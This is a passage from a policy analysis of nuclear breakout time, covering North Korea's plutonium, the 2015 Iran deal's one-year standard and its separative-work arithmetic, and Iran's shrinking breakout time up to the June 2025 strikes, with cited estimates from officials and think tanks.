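Analysts had estimated that North Korea could separate enough plutonium for a bomb within weeks of restarting the plant, and it apparently did. Anyone who took the estimate as the time to a weapon was wrong by more than three years, judging by the first nuclear test, and by more than six if the weapon had to work properly. Breakout time by definition ends when the material is ready, so the mistake was to treat the material as a finished bomb, as American officials had done since 1993.

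Hymans is right about that error, but he wants to classify states accurately, and his preferred marker, a nuclear test, comes too late to warn a government trying to prevent a bomb. By the time North Korea tested, inspectors had been unable to monitor its plutonium for almost four years.

### What the warning achieved

The 1994 warning led to a freeze that removed most of North Korea's potential plutonium output, even after the agreement collapsed. At 5.6 kg a year, the small reactor would have made about 45 kg more during the eight years of the freeze. Stopping work on the two larger reactors mattered more, because the CIA estimated that they could make about 275 kg a year once finished. North Korean engineers said that the one at Yongbyon was within a year of completion when work stopped. When Hecker saw it in 2004, its concrete was cracked and its steel corroded, and he thought that finishing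 it would take a major construction project.

In 2003 the warning was better but had almost no effect. Other governments knew where the fuel was, roughly how much plutonium it held and how soon North Korea could extract it. Detection time was zero because North Korea announced each step. The IAEA's board called for cooperation on 6 January, and four days later North Korea left the treaty. In the inequality, nine or ten weeks of breakout time fell short only because no response was coming. Other governments had another three and a half years before the nuclear test and did not prevent that either.

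Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, makes a similar judgement in his foreword to Levite and Dalton. He lists Iraq as a failure of intelligence and North Korea as a failure of policymakers. This is fair for the plutonium in the stored fuel, but it understates the intelligence agencies' share of the blame. The belief that North Korea already had one or two bombs rested on an uncertain estimate of old plutonium, yet it made five more seem less important and so weakened the case for acting on a much better estimate of new plutonium. Sokolski argued in December 2002 that continuing the freeze would have little short-term value for this reason. Hymans reports that analysts of opposing political views thought the supposed arsenal helped explain why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and not North Korea.

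The uranium warning also had a perverse effect. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments because of a plant that the CIA expected around the middle of the decade, and North Korea responded by reopening a plutonium route that took about two months. It is impossible to know whether firmer action in 2003 would have worked without causing unacceptable harm. In 1994 Carter had gone to Pyongyang because he feared that sanctions would lead to war. In January 2004 Kim Gye-gwan asked Hecker's group whether the United States would hold back if it decided that North Korea had crossed a red line by finishing the reprocessing. By North Korea's account, it had finished six months earlier.

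## The 2015 Iran deal: one year of breakout time as a treaty standard

The 1994 agreement with North Korea froze its plants but left the spent fuel in the country, so its breakout time stayed at weeks or months. In the negotiations with Iran, the United States and its partners aimed to lengthen the breakout time to one year, and they used that target to work out how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran could keep. Iran concluded the resulting agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union.

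### Breakout time before the limits

In September 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security put the breakout time at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, at six months. *Greg Jones response to ISIS critique of NPEC calculations* defended an estimate of two months for the same programme. By 2012 the Institute had lowered its estimate to between two and four months, which it meant as a minimum, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. In October 2013 the Institute lowered it again, to between 1.0 and 1.6 months.

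For its 2013 estimate, the Institute assumed that Iran would use the centrifuges it had installed. It also assumed, in a passage quoted in Jewish Journal's *Iran weeks away from nuke* (2013), that Iran would enrich its August stocks in three steps. Iran would also have to use up all its uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%. International Business Times' *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* also reported a more speculative scenario, in which an ideally arranged secret plant would make enough uranium for a bomb in one to two weeks.

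The official American estimate of Iran's breakout time for the same period was two to three months. The Arms Control Association attributes this largely to Iran's stock of about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran also had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and enough uranium enriched to 3.67% for about six bombs.

Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted the 20% gas it had. That should have lengthened its breakout time, yet American officials were still estimating two to three months in 2015. The later estimate seems sound. By the separative work formula, 10,180 IR-1s (roughly the number running in late 2014) would need 2.6 months to turn 3.67% uranium into one significant quantity if each did 0.8 SWU a year. The same estimate was therefore probably too long for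 2013, when Iran still had the 20% gas.

### How the limits add up to a year

The agreement sets limits on the inputs and does not mention the year. Moniz (2015), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, attributed the one-year breakout time to the uranium limits "taken together". Ernest Moniz, a physicist, was then the American energy secretary. These were the main limits:

| Input | Before the agreement | Limit | Duration |
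|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,180 IR-1s, out of more than 19,000 machines installed | 5,060 IR-1s, out of 6,104 installed | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium gas | Almost 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Nearly 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, the underground plant | About 700 centrifuges running | None | 15 years |

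The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, a little over a quarter of what Iran would need for a significant quantity, and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. The enrichment would take about 3,940 SWU in total with 0.4% tails, and 5,060 centrifuges provide about 4,050 SWU a year. The next table uses the same assumptions but removes each limit in turn.

| Limits in force | Work for one significant quantity | Breakout time |
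|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,760 SWU | 2.6 months |
| Centrifuge limit only | 1,760 SWU | 5.2 months |
| Stock limit only | 3,940 SWU | 5.8 months |
| Both | 3,940 SWU | 11.7 months |

Each limit alone roughly doubles the breakout time, but to less than six months. The stock limit adds slightly more time than the centrifuge limit. Its advantage is larger in practice, because an operator with 12,000 kg of gas could leave more uranium-235 in the tails and finish sooner. If Iran could also have started all of the thousands of centrifuges it had installed but was not running, the stock limit alone would have given only about two and a half months, and removing the machines would have mattered more than limiting the stock.

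The cap on enrichment level makes the stock limit meaningful. If Iran had held its 300 kg of gas at 20% instead of 3.67%, it would have had more than enough for one weapon, and the permitted centrifuges could have finished the enrichment in about six weeks.

The deal limited centrifuge research because better machines would have shortened the breakout time. Iran could test advanced centrifuges only at Natanz and at a reduced pace, and for ten years it could enrich uranium for its stockpile only with the IR-1.

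The agreement had separate rules for plutonium, which the one-year standard did not cover. Iran had to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to a design that would yield less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, send the spent fuel abroad and forgo reprocessing for 15 years. It also promised not to work on uranium metal for 15 years and never to develop certain explosive systems. Moniz argued that these promises added time beyond the year. As this report defines the terms, they lengthened the time to a weapon but did not change breakout time.

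In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) told senators that his Institute's method gave an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months, and a minimum of 11 to 12 months, for about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas. In January 2019, when Iran was still observing the deal's limits, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence under President Trump, also put the breakout time at about a year.

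### Why a year

American officials presented the year as time to respond. Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, said a year would be more than enough time to detect and act on a violation (statement reproduced by the Center for Israel Education, 2015). President Obama told NPR (2015) that if Iran expelled the inspectors and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond".

In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) writes that the six powers expected to use the time first to try to bring Iran back into compliance through threats and sanctions, and could destroy its plants if that failed. Lebovic, a political scientist, doubted that a year suited either purpose, because the United States could move forces into the region and attack known sites much sooner, while new sanctions would take considerably longer to work. In his view, asking for a year showed that the United States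 was unsure whether it would act at all.

Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) found little practical difference between breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months, because American aircraft could strike within days. At a hearing in December 2014, one senator argued that with the sanctions gone, a year's warning would probably leave only the military option (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-677*).

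These objections are strongest if the only possible responses are an immediate air strike or a new sanctions campaign. But under the agreement, the old UN sanctions could return within weeks unless the Security Council agreed to block them, which would leave most of a year for negotiation under pressure. A Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) critique of Kerry's promises questioned whether a government already racing for a bomb would negotiate. It suggested that Iran might be more afraid to start if it expected prompt bombing.

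The critique also quoted Gary Samore, Obama's former coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, who said the administration needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and its allies. This explains why negotiators wanted one simple number, but none of the public explanations, including Samore's, bases the twelve months on an estimate of how long a response would take.

### What was due to happen after ten years

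Iran could begin installing advanced centrifuges for production after year 10, and the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level would end after year 15. Albright, citing American and European officials, expected breakout time to fall to about six months by year 13 and to a few days after year 15. The Associated Press later obtained Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which the parties had negotiated but not published. After seeing the plan, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) reduced its estimate for year 13 to four months. Because it is based on the plan, this estimate is better supported than the Arms Control Association's earlier expectation that limits on advanced centrifuges would hold Iran's total capacity steady from year 11 to year 13.

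Obama acknowledged in the NPR interview that in years 13 to 15 of the deal, breakout time might shrink "almost down to zero". He said that the United States would by then know much more about the programme and that a future president would have the same options he had. Rademaker, in *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, asked why a year of breakout time that was so important in 2015 would no longer matter 10 or 15 years later.

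Knowledge of Iran's programme would not have made up for a shorter breakout time. Albright warned that once breakout took days, inspectors might learn of the first one or two bombs' worth of material only after Iran had made it. Detection would then take longer than breakout, so even a fast response by other governments would come too late. He also doubted that those governments would still have leverage over Iran, since the United States had lost most of its leverage over North Korea ten years after the 1994 agreement. Obama's best reply was that without a deal, Iran's breakout time would have stayed at two or three months from 2015 onwards, with less inspection.

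### Disputes over the assumptions

Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in *The New York Times* in June 2015 that the limits would give a breakout time of about three months. He assumed Iran would put back into service the roughly 14,000 centrifuges it could keep as spares. According to Business Insider's *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal*, he also assumed 29 pounds of weapons-grade uranium might be enough for a bomb, while American negotiators assumed 59.

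Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would use the stored centrifuges but said that installing, balancing and starting thousands of them takes considerable time. The Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* gave Kuperman a mock prize for confusing the debate. Kuperman replied in *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* (2015) that after three months the world could no longer rule out an Iranian bomb, even if Iran might be bluffing.

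Most of Kuperman's reduction comes from assuming that a bomb needs less uranium. With 29 pounds, about 13 kg, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would need only a little over four months, even without the spares. Halving the amount cuts the time by more than half because the 300 kg stock then supplies over half of the material instead of a quarter. But Iran would have to build a fairly compact bomb without test data, so Kuperman's figure is a worst case.

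The argument about stored centrifuges was harder to settle. Moniz told the Senate that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall everything it had dismantled, a rate Albright put at about two or three cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) a month. Albright calculated that even at two a month, breakout time would fall to nine or ten months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, and to six or seven if it started with its roughly 1,000 more powerful IR-2m machines. He thought the first reduction was insignificant given the uncertainties, but the second appeared to contradict the official claim of twelve months. He recommended dismantling the IR-2m machines in a way that would make them hard to reuse.

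Nobody could test in advance how fast Iran could reinstall centrifuges. The FPRI critique pointed out that North Korea had taken less time than expected to reverse many of the steps meant to disable its plants. It also cited Olli Heinonen's warning that Iran might have thousands more IR-2m centrifuges, or their parts, outside the known sites. Albright thought the agreement's rules for counting centrifuge parts could not rule this out.

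Heinonen and Simon Henderson reached eight months by questioning the official figure for IR-1 output and adding 1,044 centrifuges that Iran could keep at Fordow for making non-nuclear isotopes. Estimates for nearly the same limits thus ranged from three to fourteen months. The official estimate of one year was near the upper end, although the administration had presented it as the minimum.

### One bomb or several

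Both supporters and opponents of the deal attacked the one-bomb standard. Walsh (2014), in *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran*, observed that if Iran tested its first device, it would have none left, and that even two bombs would be a smaller arsenal than any in history. He concluded that a flawed definition should not deprive negotiators of the chance to put Iran under intrusive inspections. The FPRI critique made the same point about testing but favored a stricter deal, arguing that if Iran was further from a usable arsenal than Kerry implied, there was still time to press for better terms.

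The Arms Control Association, which also thinks one untested bomb would be of little use to Iran, worried that the standard could help justify a military strike. People who believe they must stop a state before it has its first significant quantity may overlook the time it still needs to turn that material into a weapon.

The agreement looks stronger when measured by the time Iran would need to produce material for two bombs. Iran could use its permitted stock of enriched uranium toward the first bomb, but would have to make the material for the second entirely from natural uranium. On the assumptions used above, producing enough for both would take about 26 months under the limits and about five months without them. This advantage disappears if other governments would treat Iran as a nuclear power once it had material for a single bomb, as American officials had treated North Korea.

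### Secret plants and inspections

The most fundamental objection to breakout time was that Iran, if it sought a bomb, would probably not use its inspected plants. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, listed the six countries the IAEA had found violating their commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All had hidden nuclear work, and none, he wrote, had brazenly diverted material under inspection. Iran built Natanz in secret until the plant was exposed in 2002. It resumed tunnelling at Fordow in 2006 and declared that plant only in September 2009, when Western governments were about to reveal it.

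Acton therefore wanted the negotiators to give way on centrifuge numbers in exchange for more transparency. For example, Iran could let inspectors take environmental samples in any public place, monitor the non-nuclear supplies needed to make uranium gas, and interview scientists without minders. Crisis Group agreed that the preoccupation with breakout distracted from the measures that would expose a secret plant.

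The history is less one-sided than Acton suggests. Two of his six countries also turned to inspected reactor fuel, Iraq in 1990 and North Korea in 2003. Safeguards may also partly explain why open breakouts are rare. Acton attributes Iran's secrecy to how well the IAEA monitors declared sites. If negotiators had relaxed the limits at declared sites because nobody was using those sites to break out, they might have made a breakout more attractive.

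Defenders of the final agreement said that it dealt with both routes. It limited the known plants and let inspectors monitor centrifuge production and, for 25 years, the uranium supply. A secret programme would therefore need its own ore, conversion plant and centrifuge workshop, or would have to divert supplies from monitored sites. Lebovic explains that such overlap makes detection more likely, because cheating at one stage can leave a discrepancy at another.

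The limits would also have slowed a secret plant. Under the agreement, Iran could delay inspectors' access to a site for at most 24 days. Albright judged that this was long enough to clear out and disguise a site with tens or at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges, but not one with thousands. A site with 300 IR-2m machines, at his estimate of about 4 SWU each, would need almost four years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium. If Iran still had its large stock of 3.67% uranium and could divert enough of it, the same site would need about a year and a half. Having several such sites would shorten both times. So would better centrifuges, which is another reason to limit centrifuge research.

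It was less clear how well inspections would work in a dispute. Moniz recalled that Iran had delayed access to a suspected site in Tehran for six months in 2003, but the IAEA's samples still revealed nuclear work. According to Albright, however, Iran had cleaned the site but forgotten to replace a ventilation duct. At its next suspect site, Lavizan-Shian, it demolished the buildings and scraped away the earth, and inspectors found no nuclear material. Albright still expected the agreement's verification to be adequate for the first 10 to 15 years if governments corrected some weaknesses.

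### Intent and red lines

Lebovic thought that supporters and critics of the deal argued about technical measures when they disagreed about what Iran wanted. By many such measures, Japan and South Korea were closer to a bomb than Iran, but their programmes alarmed few people in Washington. Critics warned both that Iran would cheat at once and that it would wait for the limits to expire, but a country in enough of a hurry to cheat at once would be unlikely to wait. Supporters justified exceptional limits by the danger that Iran might rush for a bomb, then assumed that this danger would have faded by the time the limits ended. Crisis Group noted that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years and that this had not led it to build a weapon.

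Obama argued that the deal was worthwhile whether or not Iran changed. He was right that limits are useful against a hostile government, but such a government might be the most willing to break them. Any estimate of how much protection a year of breakout time offers therefore still depends partly on a judgement of intent.

Research on red lines raises a different problem, which is how a state behaves once it knows what others are measuring. A red line is a limit on nuclear progress beyond which a state risks punishment. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, found that scholars had written almost nothing about the trade-offs between different lines. They asked how a state could exploit the weaknesses in each one to advance while limiting the punishment. Lebovic warned that a state can take an explicit line as permission to "snuggle up" to it. The government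 that drew the line may then have to act mainly to protect its credibility.

Israel drew such a line in September 2012, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Iran stayed below that amount, though by late 2013 it had nearly enough. Meanwhile, it kept adding IR-1 centrifuges at both plants and began installing the IR-2m. The Institute's estimate of breakout time fell by about half or more between its 2012 and 2013 reports. Netanyahu's line did not prevent this expansion, though it may not have caused it, since Iran had been expanding its programme before the speech.

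The 2015 limits were better designed in this respect. The twelve-month calculation already assumed that Iran would run every permitted centrifuge and keep the full 300 kg of gas, so Iran could reach the limits without shortening the planned breakout time.

Small violations were a greater risk. The permitted centrifuges could produce about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month, which Iran would have to keep diluting or exporting to stay under the cap. If it stopped, it could blame a technical fault or a late shipment. The FPRI critique called this a "creepout". By Albright's estimate, a few hundred extra kilograms would shorten the breakout time by a few to several months, and a stock above 1,200 kg would bring it below six months. At full production, Iran would need about nine months to accumulate that much. Albright urged governments to prepare a range of smaller penalties so that they could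 respond to minor violations without restoring all the sanctions.

Iran could also make progress that breakout time did not measure. Research on advanced centrifuges gave its engineers experience and tested designs, but these gains would not shorten the estimated breakout time until Iran could install the machines in large numbers. By June 2020, two years after the United States left the agreement, Iran was operating several hundred of them.

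## Iran from 2018 to June 2025: a short breakout time and no known dash

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year and then began to exceed them, at first notifying the IAEA of each step in advance. By the spring of 2022 its breakout time had fallen from about a year to a week or two. It stayed there for more than three years, until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. During that time neither American intelligence nor the IAEA reported a dash for weapons-grade uranium or a decision to build a bomb.

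### From a year to less than a week

Most of the later estimates came from American officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) and its 2026 update collect several of them. Hansler reported another, from the Pentagon's Colin Kahl, in *Top US Defense official says Iran could produce ‘one bomb’s worth’*. Blinken gave "one or two weeks" as the realistic figure in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken At Aspen Security Forum Fireside Chat* (2024). Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso made an independent calculation for 2025 in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2025).

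| Date | Breakout time | Who estimated it | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Dan Coats, US intelligence | Nothing: Iran was observing the limits |
| February 2020 | 3.1 to 4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard | Larger stock, much of it at 4.5% |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Range given by the Arms Control Association | Several hundred advanced centrifuges running |
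| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official | Stocks of 20% and 60% uranium, more advanced centrifuges |
| Early 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, Pentagon | Larger 60% stock, no real change in the estimate |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | General Mark Milley | The same |
| July 2024 | One or two weeks | Antony Blinken, secretary of state | The same |
| March 2025 | Less than a week | Albright and colleagues | More IR-6 centrifuges at the Fordow plant |
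| May 2025 | Probably less than a week | Defense Intelligence Agency | Faster production of 60% uranium |

Part of the first drop came from a change of assumption. The February 2020 estimate included Iran's stored IR-2m centrifuges, which the twelve-month estimate had left out. Albright and Burkhard estimate that with those centrifuges included both times, the breakout time fell from seven or eight months to 3.8. The rest of the drop came from Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium. Iran passed the 300 kg cap on 1 July 2019 and was enriching to 4.5% a week later. Once it had about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, it could skip the slowest stage of enrichment, which starts from natural uranium.

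The second drop, from months to about a week, followed Iran's move to 20% and then 60% enrichment during 2021. Iran was also installing better centrifuges, and the separative work formula can show how much each change contributed. The table below compares the centrifuges and stock that the deal permitted with those Iran had in February 2025, when its working centrifuges had a capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year. The target is one significant quantity, and the 60% cases assume 20% tails.

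| Centrifuges | Starting stock | Work remaining | Enrichment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the deal | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 3,940 SWU | 11.7 months |
| Running in February 2025 | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 3,940 SWU | 33 days |
| Permitted by the deal | Ample uranium at 60% | 62 SWU | 6 days |
| Running in February 2025 | Ample uranium at 60% | 62 SWU | Half a day |

Ten times the centrifuge capacity would have cut the year to about a month. The stock of 60% enriched uranium would have cut it to six days, even with the old machines. Together, the two changes would give half a day on paper, which no real plant would achieve. Below about a week, the estimate depends mostly on set-up time, and adding centrifuges hardly changes it.

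State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had returned to the deal's limits, its breakout time would have risen but stayed under a year. Iranian engineers had learned to run advanced centrifuges, which they would presumably have used in a breakout, and an agreement could not remove that experience.

A change at Fordow in December 2024 also came close to testing the production rate. Operators began feeding 20% uranium, instead of 5%, into the two linked groups of IR-6 centrifuges that made 60% uranium there. According to Albright and colleagues, the two groups then consumed about 112 kg of feed a month and produced 31.9 kg at 60%, nearly seven times as much as before. By the formula, that is about 142 SWU a month, or a little over 5 a year for each machine, close to Goldston's figure of 5.2. At that rate, the two groups could have turned 60% uranium into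 a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about 13 days, and four such groups could have done it in under a week. Nobody had seen Iran enrich to 90%, but the official estimates agreed with the production that inspectors had measured at 60%.

### Zero, a week or twelve days

In June 2022 the Institute for Science and International Security announced that Iran's breakout time had reached zero. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued that Iran could make a nuclear explosive directly from its 60% enriched uranium, of which inspectors had just reported 43.1 kg. That amount contains almost 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity, which does not require 90% enrichment. Fifteen months later the Institute estimated twelve days, as reported in The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023).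 The estimate was longer because the Institute was now giving the time to reach 90%, as American officials did, and not because Iran's programme had gone backwards.

According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most of the debate had overlooked the possibility of using 60% uranium directly in a weapon. The Arms Control Association accepts that this is technically possible but thinks Iran was unlikely to build such a device. From mid-2022 onwards, breakout time was zero if it means the time to weapons-usable material, but one or two weeks if it means the time to the material Iran had designed its weapons around. Much of the variation between zero and fifteen days in these years comes from the choice of definition and from different allowances for set-up.

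According to a commentary in Al-Monitor (2022), making fissile material, normally the longest part of a weapons programme, had become the shortest for Iran. The commentary also judged Iran's breakout time too short for anyone to count on detecting a dash before it ended.

### What Iran was known to have done

American intelligence agencies held throughout that Iran had stopped its organised weapons programme in 2003. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme. The agencies added that pressure on him to reauthorise it had probably grown. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 17 June that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to move to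 a weapon.

The evidence was good for the known enrichment plants. The IAEA (2025) had verified the enrichment capacity at Fordow as recently as 28 May. The Arms Control Association notes in *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* that inspectors regularly visited both main plants and reported no diversion of material. Enrichment to 90% at either plant would probably have been detected, though Albright warned that Iran might have delayed the inspectors long enough to finish it.

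Elsewhere inspectors saw much less. Iran ended their access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the agency said that it could never reconstruct what the workshops had made since then. The 60% stock made this gap more dangerous, because a secret plant supplied with 60% uranium would have needed only a few hundred centrifuges, rather than the thousands needed to start from natural uranium. Sneak-out therefore became easier over the same years that the breakout time shortened. Neither the American government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence that Iran was making material in secret.

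Iran showed signs of weapons-related work. Israeli and American officials disclosed in 2024 that Iranian scientists had been running computer models relevant to a nuclear explosion. In October 2024, Israel bombed a building at the Parchin military complex where it suspected research on explosives. In February 2025, *The New York Times* reported that a secret team was looking for a faster and cruder way to build a bomb. Until early 2024, American intelligence reports stated that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. In July 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence dropped that sentence and wrote that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device".

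These signs fit preparation for a possible decision at least as well as they fit a decision already made. Iran also had reasons to stay close to a bomb without building one. In *Blocking the Breakout*, written for an American group that favours close military cooperation with Israel, Noronha (2024) argued that this position gave Iran bargaining power and some protection without the drawbacks of having a bomb. He argued that Iran could accumulate more uranium enriched to 60% or below and provoke little beyond protest, but that enriching to 90% risked an attack. Iran's behaviour closely matches this account. Its stock of 60% uranium grew from 43 kg in May 2022 to 142 kg two years later and, according to PBS News' *Iran increases stock of near weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says*, to 408.6 kg by 17 May 2025.

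### The dispute of June 2025

When Israel attacked, it and the United States did not seriously disagree about Iran's breakout time. Just Security's *Why War?* (2025) describes a consensus about Iran's enrichment capability and a dispute about weaponisation and intent. On 10 June General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, testified that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in about a week and enough for ten weapons in three weeks. Nonpro Archive's *Eyes on the Prize* (2025), an independent calculation from the day after the first strikes, estimated that one group of centrifuges at Fordow could enrich enough uranium for a weapon in 21 days and that seven such groups were available.

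Estimates of the time to a weapon varied much more. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story, put the prewar American estimate at three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb. CBS News described a 21 June summary for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that gave a range of three to eight months. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) cited four people who said Iran was up to three years from being able to deliver a weapon to a target. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, the Israeli intelligence service Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

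| Who estimated | What Iran would have at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| State Department official, April 2022 | Weaponisation steps complete | About a year |
| General Milley, March 2023 | A nuclear weapon | Several months |
| American agencies, before June 2025 | Material and a bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| Summary for the Joint Chiefs, June 2025 | A nuclear device | 3 to 8 months |
| American assessment reported by CNN, June 2025 | A weapon it could deliver to a target | Up to 3 years |
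| Mossad, as CSIS reports it | A crude device | 15 days |

Much of the spread arises because analysts define a weapon differently. According to CSIS, American analysts tend to mean one that Iran could deliver, while Israeli analysts tend to mean the first rudimentary device. This doesn't explain the whole spread, since the estimates of three to eight months and of 15 days both seem to describe a simple device. The rest must come from different judgments of how much of the work Iran had already done, which no inspector could measure. When Benjamin Netanyahu announced the attack, he gave a looser estimate than his own intelligence service, saying it could be a year or it could be months.

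The collapse in breakout time had little effect on these longer estimates. In 2015 American intelligence thought that Iran would need a year for the material and a year for the other steps, and could do both at once, so the total was about a year. If the material takes a week and the other steps still take a year, the total is still about a year. The estimates fell to three to six months because views of weaponisation changed. Iran's stock allowed it to produce the material late, after it had quietly finished everything else.

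Several public statements confused the time needed to produce bomb-grade uranium with the time needed to build a weapon. President Trump said that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb. Sherman (2025), checking the claim for PolitiFact, found that this was roughly true of bomb-grade uranium, but that experts estimated a launch-ready weapon was months to two years away. Gabbard, whose March testimony Trump had called wrong, then said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly.

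On intent, the Israeli military said on 13 June that Iran had a secret plan to advance every part of a weapon and that its scientists were working on the components. If so, a formal order from Khamenei would matter less, because most of the work would be done before he gave it. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the 15-day figure. An order given two weeks before a bomb would be nearly useless as a warning, but it would be worth waiting for if the bomb were still six months away. Davenport notes that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence showing a decision to build a weapon.

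John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, reached a similar conclusion from the uranium alone. He told senators on 17 June that denying Iran's intent was like watching a football team march 99 yards to the one-yard line and saying that it did not mean to score. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it was "irrelevant" whether an order to build a weapon had been given. Netanyahu's office had said that the IAEA's latest stockpile report showed Iran was "totally determined" to complete a weapons programme, as Berry reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

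Ratcliffe's image is nearly accurate for enrichment, since uranium at 60% has already had about 97% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But the weapon itself was still months away by the American estimate. Ratcliffe also assumes that the team has only one reason to advance. Iran had no convincing civilian use for 400 kg of 60% uranium, so the stock is good evidence that it wanted at least the option of a bomb. But it might have built up the same stock if it wanted only that option, to trade for sanctions relief or to deter an attack.

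### False alarm, capability or interrupted test

If read as a forecast, the short breakout time was a false alarm, since Iran could have finished the enrichment dozens of times in the 39 months between March 2022 and June 2025 but made no known dash. That criticism is fair to make of politicians who described a bomb as imminent, but the estimates covered only what Iran could do after a decision. The absence of a known dash also doesn't show that the danger was small. If the chance of a dash had been 2% a month, there would still have been about a 45% chance of seeing none in 39 months, even though the risk over a year would have been more than one in five.

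The evidence better supports reading the estimate as a correct statement of capability. Governments that disagreed about nearly everything else accepted it, and production at Fordow was consistent with it. But this supports only the parts of the argument about known material and known machines. Events before the attack did not show whether inspectors would have caught a dash in time, and could not rule out a secret plant.

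Israel's attack makes it harder to judge whether Iran's short breakout time was a useful warning. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025), Albright linked Israel's decision to growing concern about how fast Iran's programme was advancing, including its ability to make weapons-grade uranium within days. If a warning leads a government to bomb the plants, nobody can observe what the other state would have done with them. Supporters of the strikes can say they prevented a bomb, and opponents can say no bomb was coming. The absence of a bomb in June 2025 is equally consistent with both claims. A successful sanctions campaign would create the same problem. Warnings that governments act on therefore provide less evidence of whether the indicator works than warnings they ignore, which is a serious limitation when there are so few cases.

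Iranian records might one day show whether Khamenei or anyone else had given an order, just as Iraqi documents and a defector eventually revealed Iraq's crash programme of 1990. Breakout time had been near its minimum since 2022, so it cannot explain why Israel attacked in 2025 and not in 2023. It looks more like a standing justification for the attack than the trigger. By 2025, Israel had severely weakened Iran's allies in Gaza and Lebanon and destroyed much of Iran's air defences, Iran was rebuilding its missile arsenal, and reports of weaponisation work had multiplied. Eyal Zamir, Israel's military chief, cited the missiles and the weakened allies alongside the nuclear advances.

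It was a powerful justification because a breakout time of a week left almost no room for detection and response. Diplomacy and sanctions cannot work that fast, and even an air strike would need to be ready in advance. A government determined to stop Iran from producing the material for a weapon, and not only from building one, had to rely on deterrence or act before it saw any sign of a breakout. Waiting for signs of weaponisation would have given it several more months, by the American estimate, but it would have seen less of what Iran was doing.

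### An indicator at its floor

The Institute also publishes an index of the Iranian threat, which scores six categories by judgement rather than measurement, each out of 30 points. Breakout time reached the maximum score in 2022, so that score could not rise when Iran doubled both its 60% stock and its advanced centrifuges between February 2024 and the spring of 2025. The total still rose from 151 to 157 because of changes in other categories. In *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues added six points for weaponisation, five for sensitive nuclear capabilities and three for lack of transparency, and subtracted eight because Iran had become less able to attack others.

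This is a general property of evidence. A reading should change someone's estimate of a dash only so far as it is likelier when a dash is coming than when none is:

**odds after the reading = odds before × P(reading if a dash is planned) / P(reading if none is planned)**

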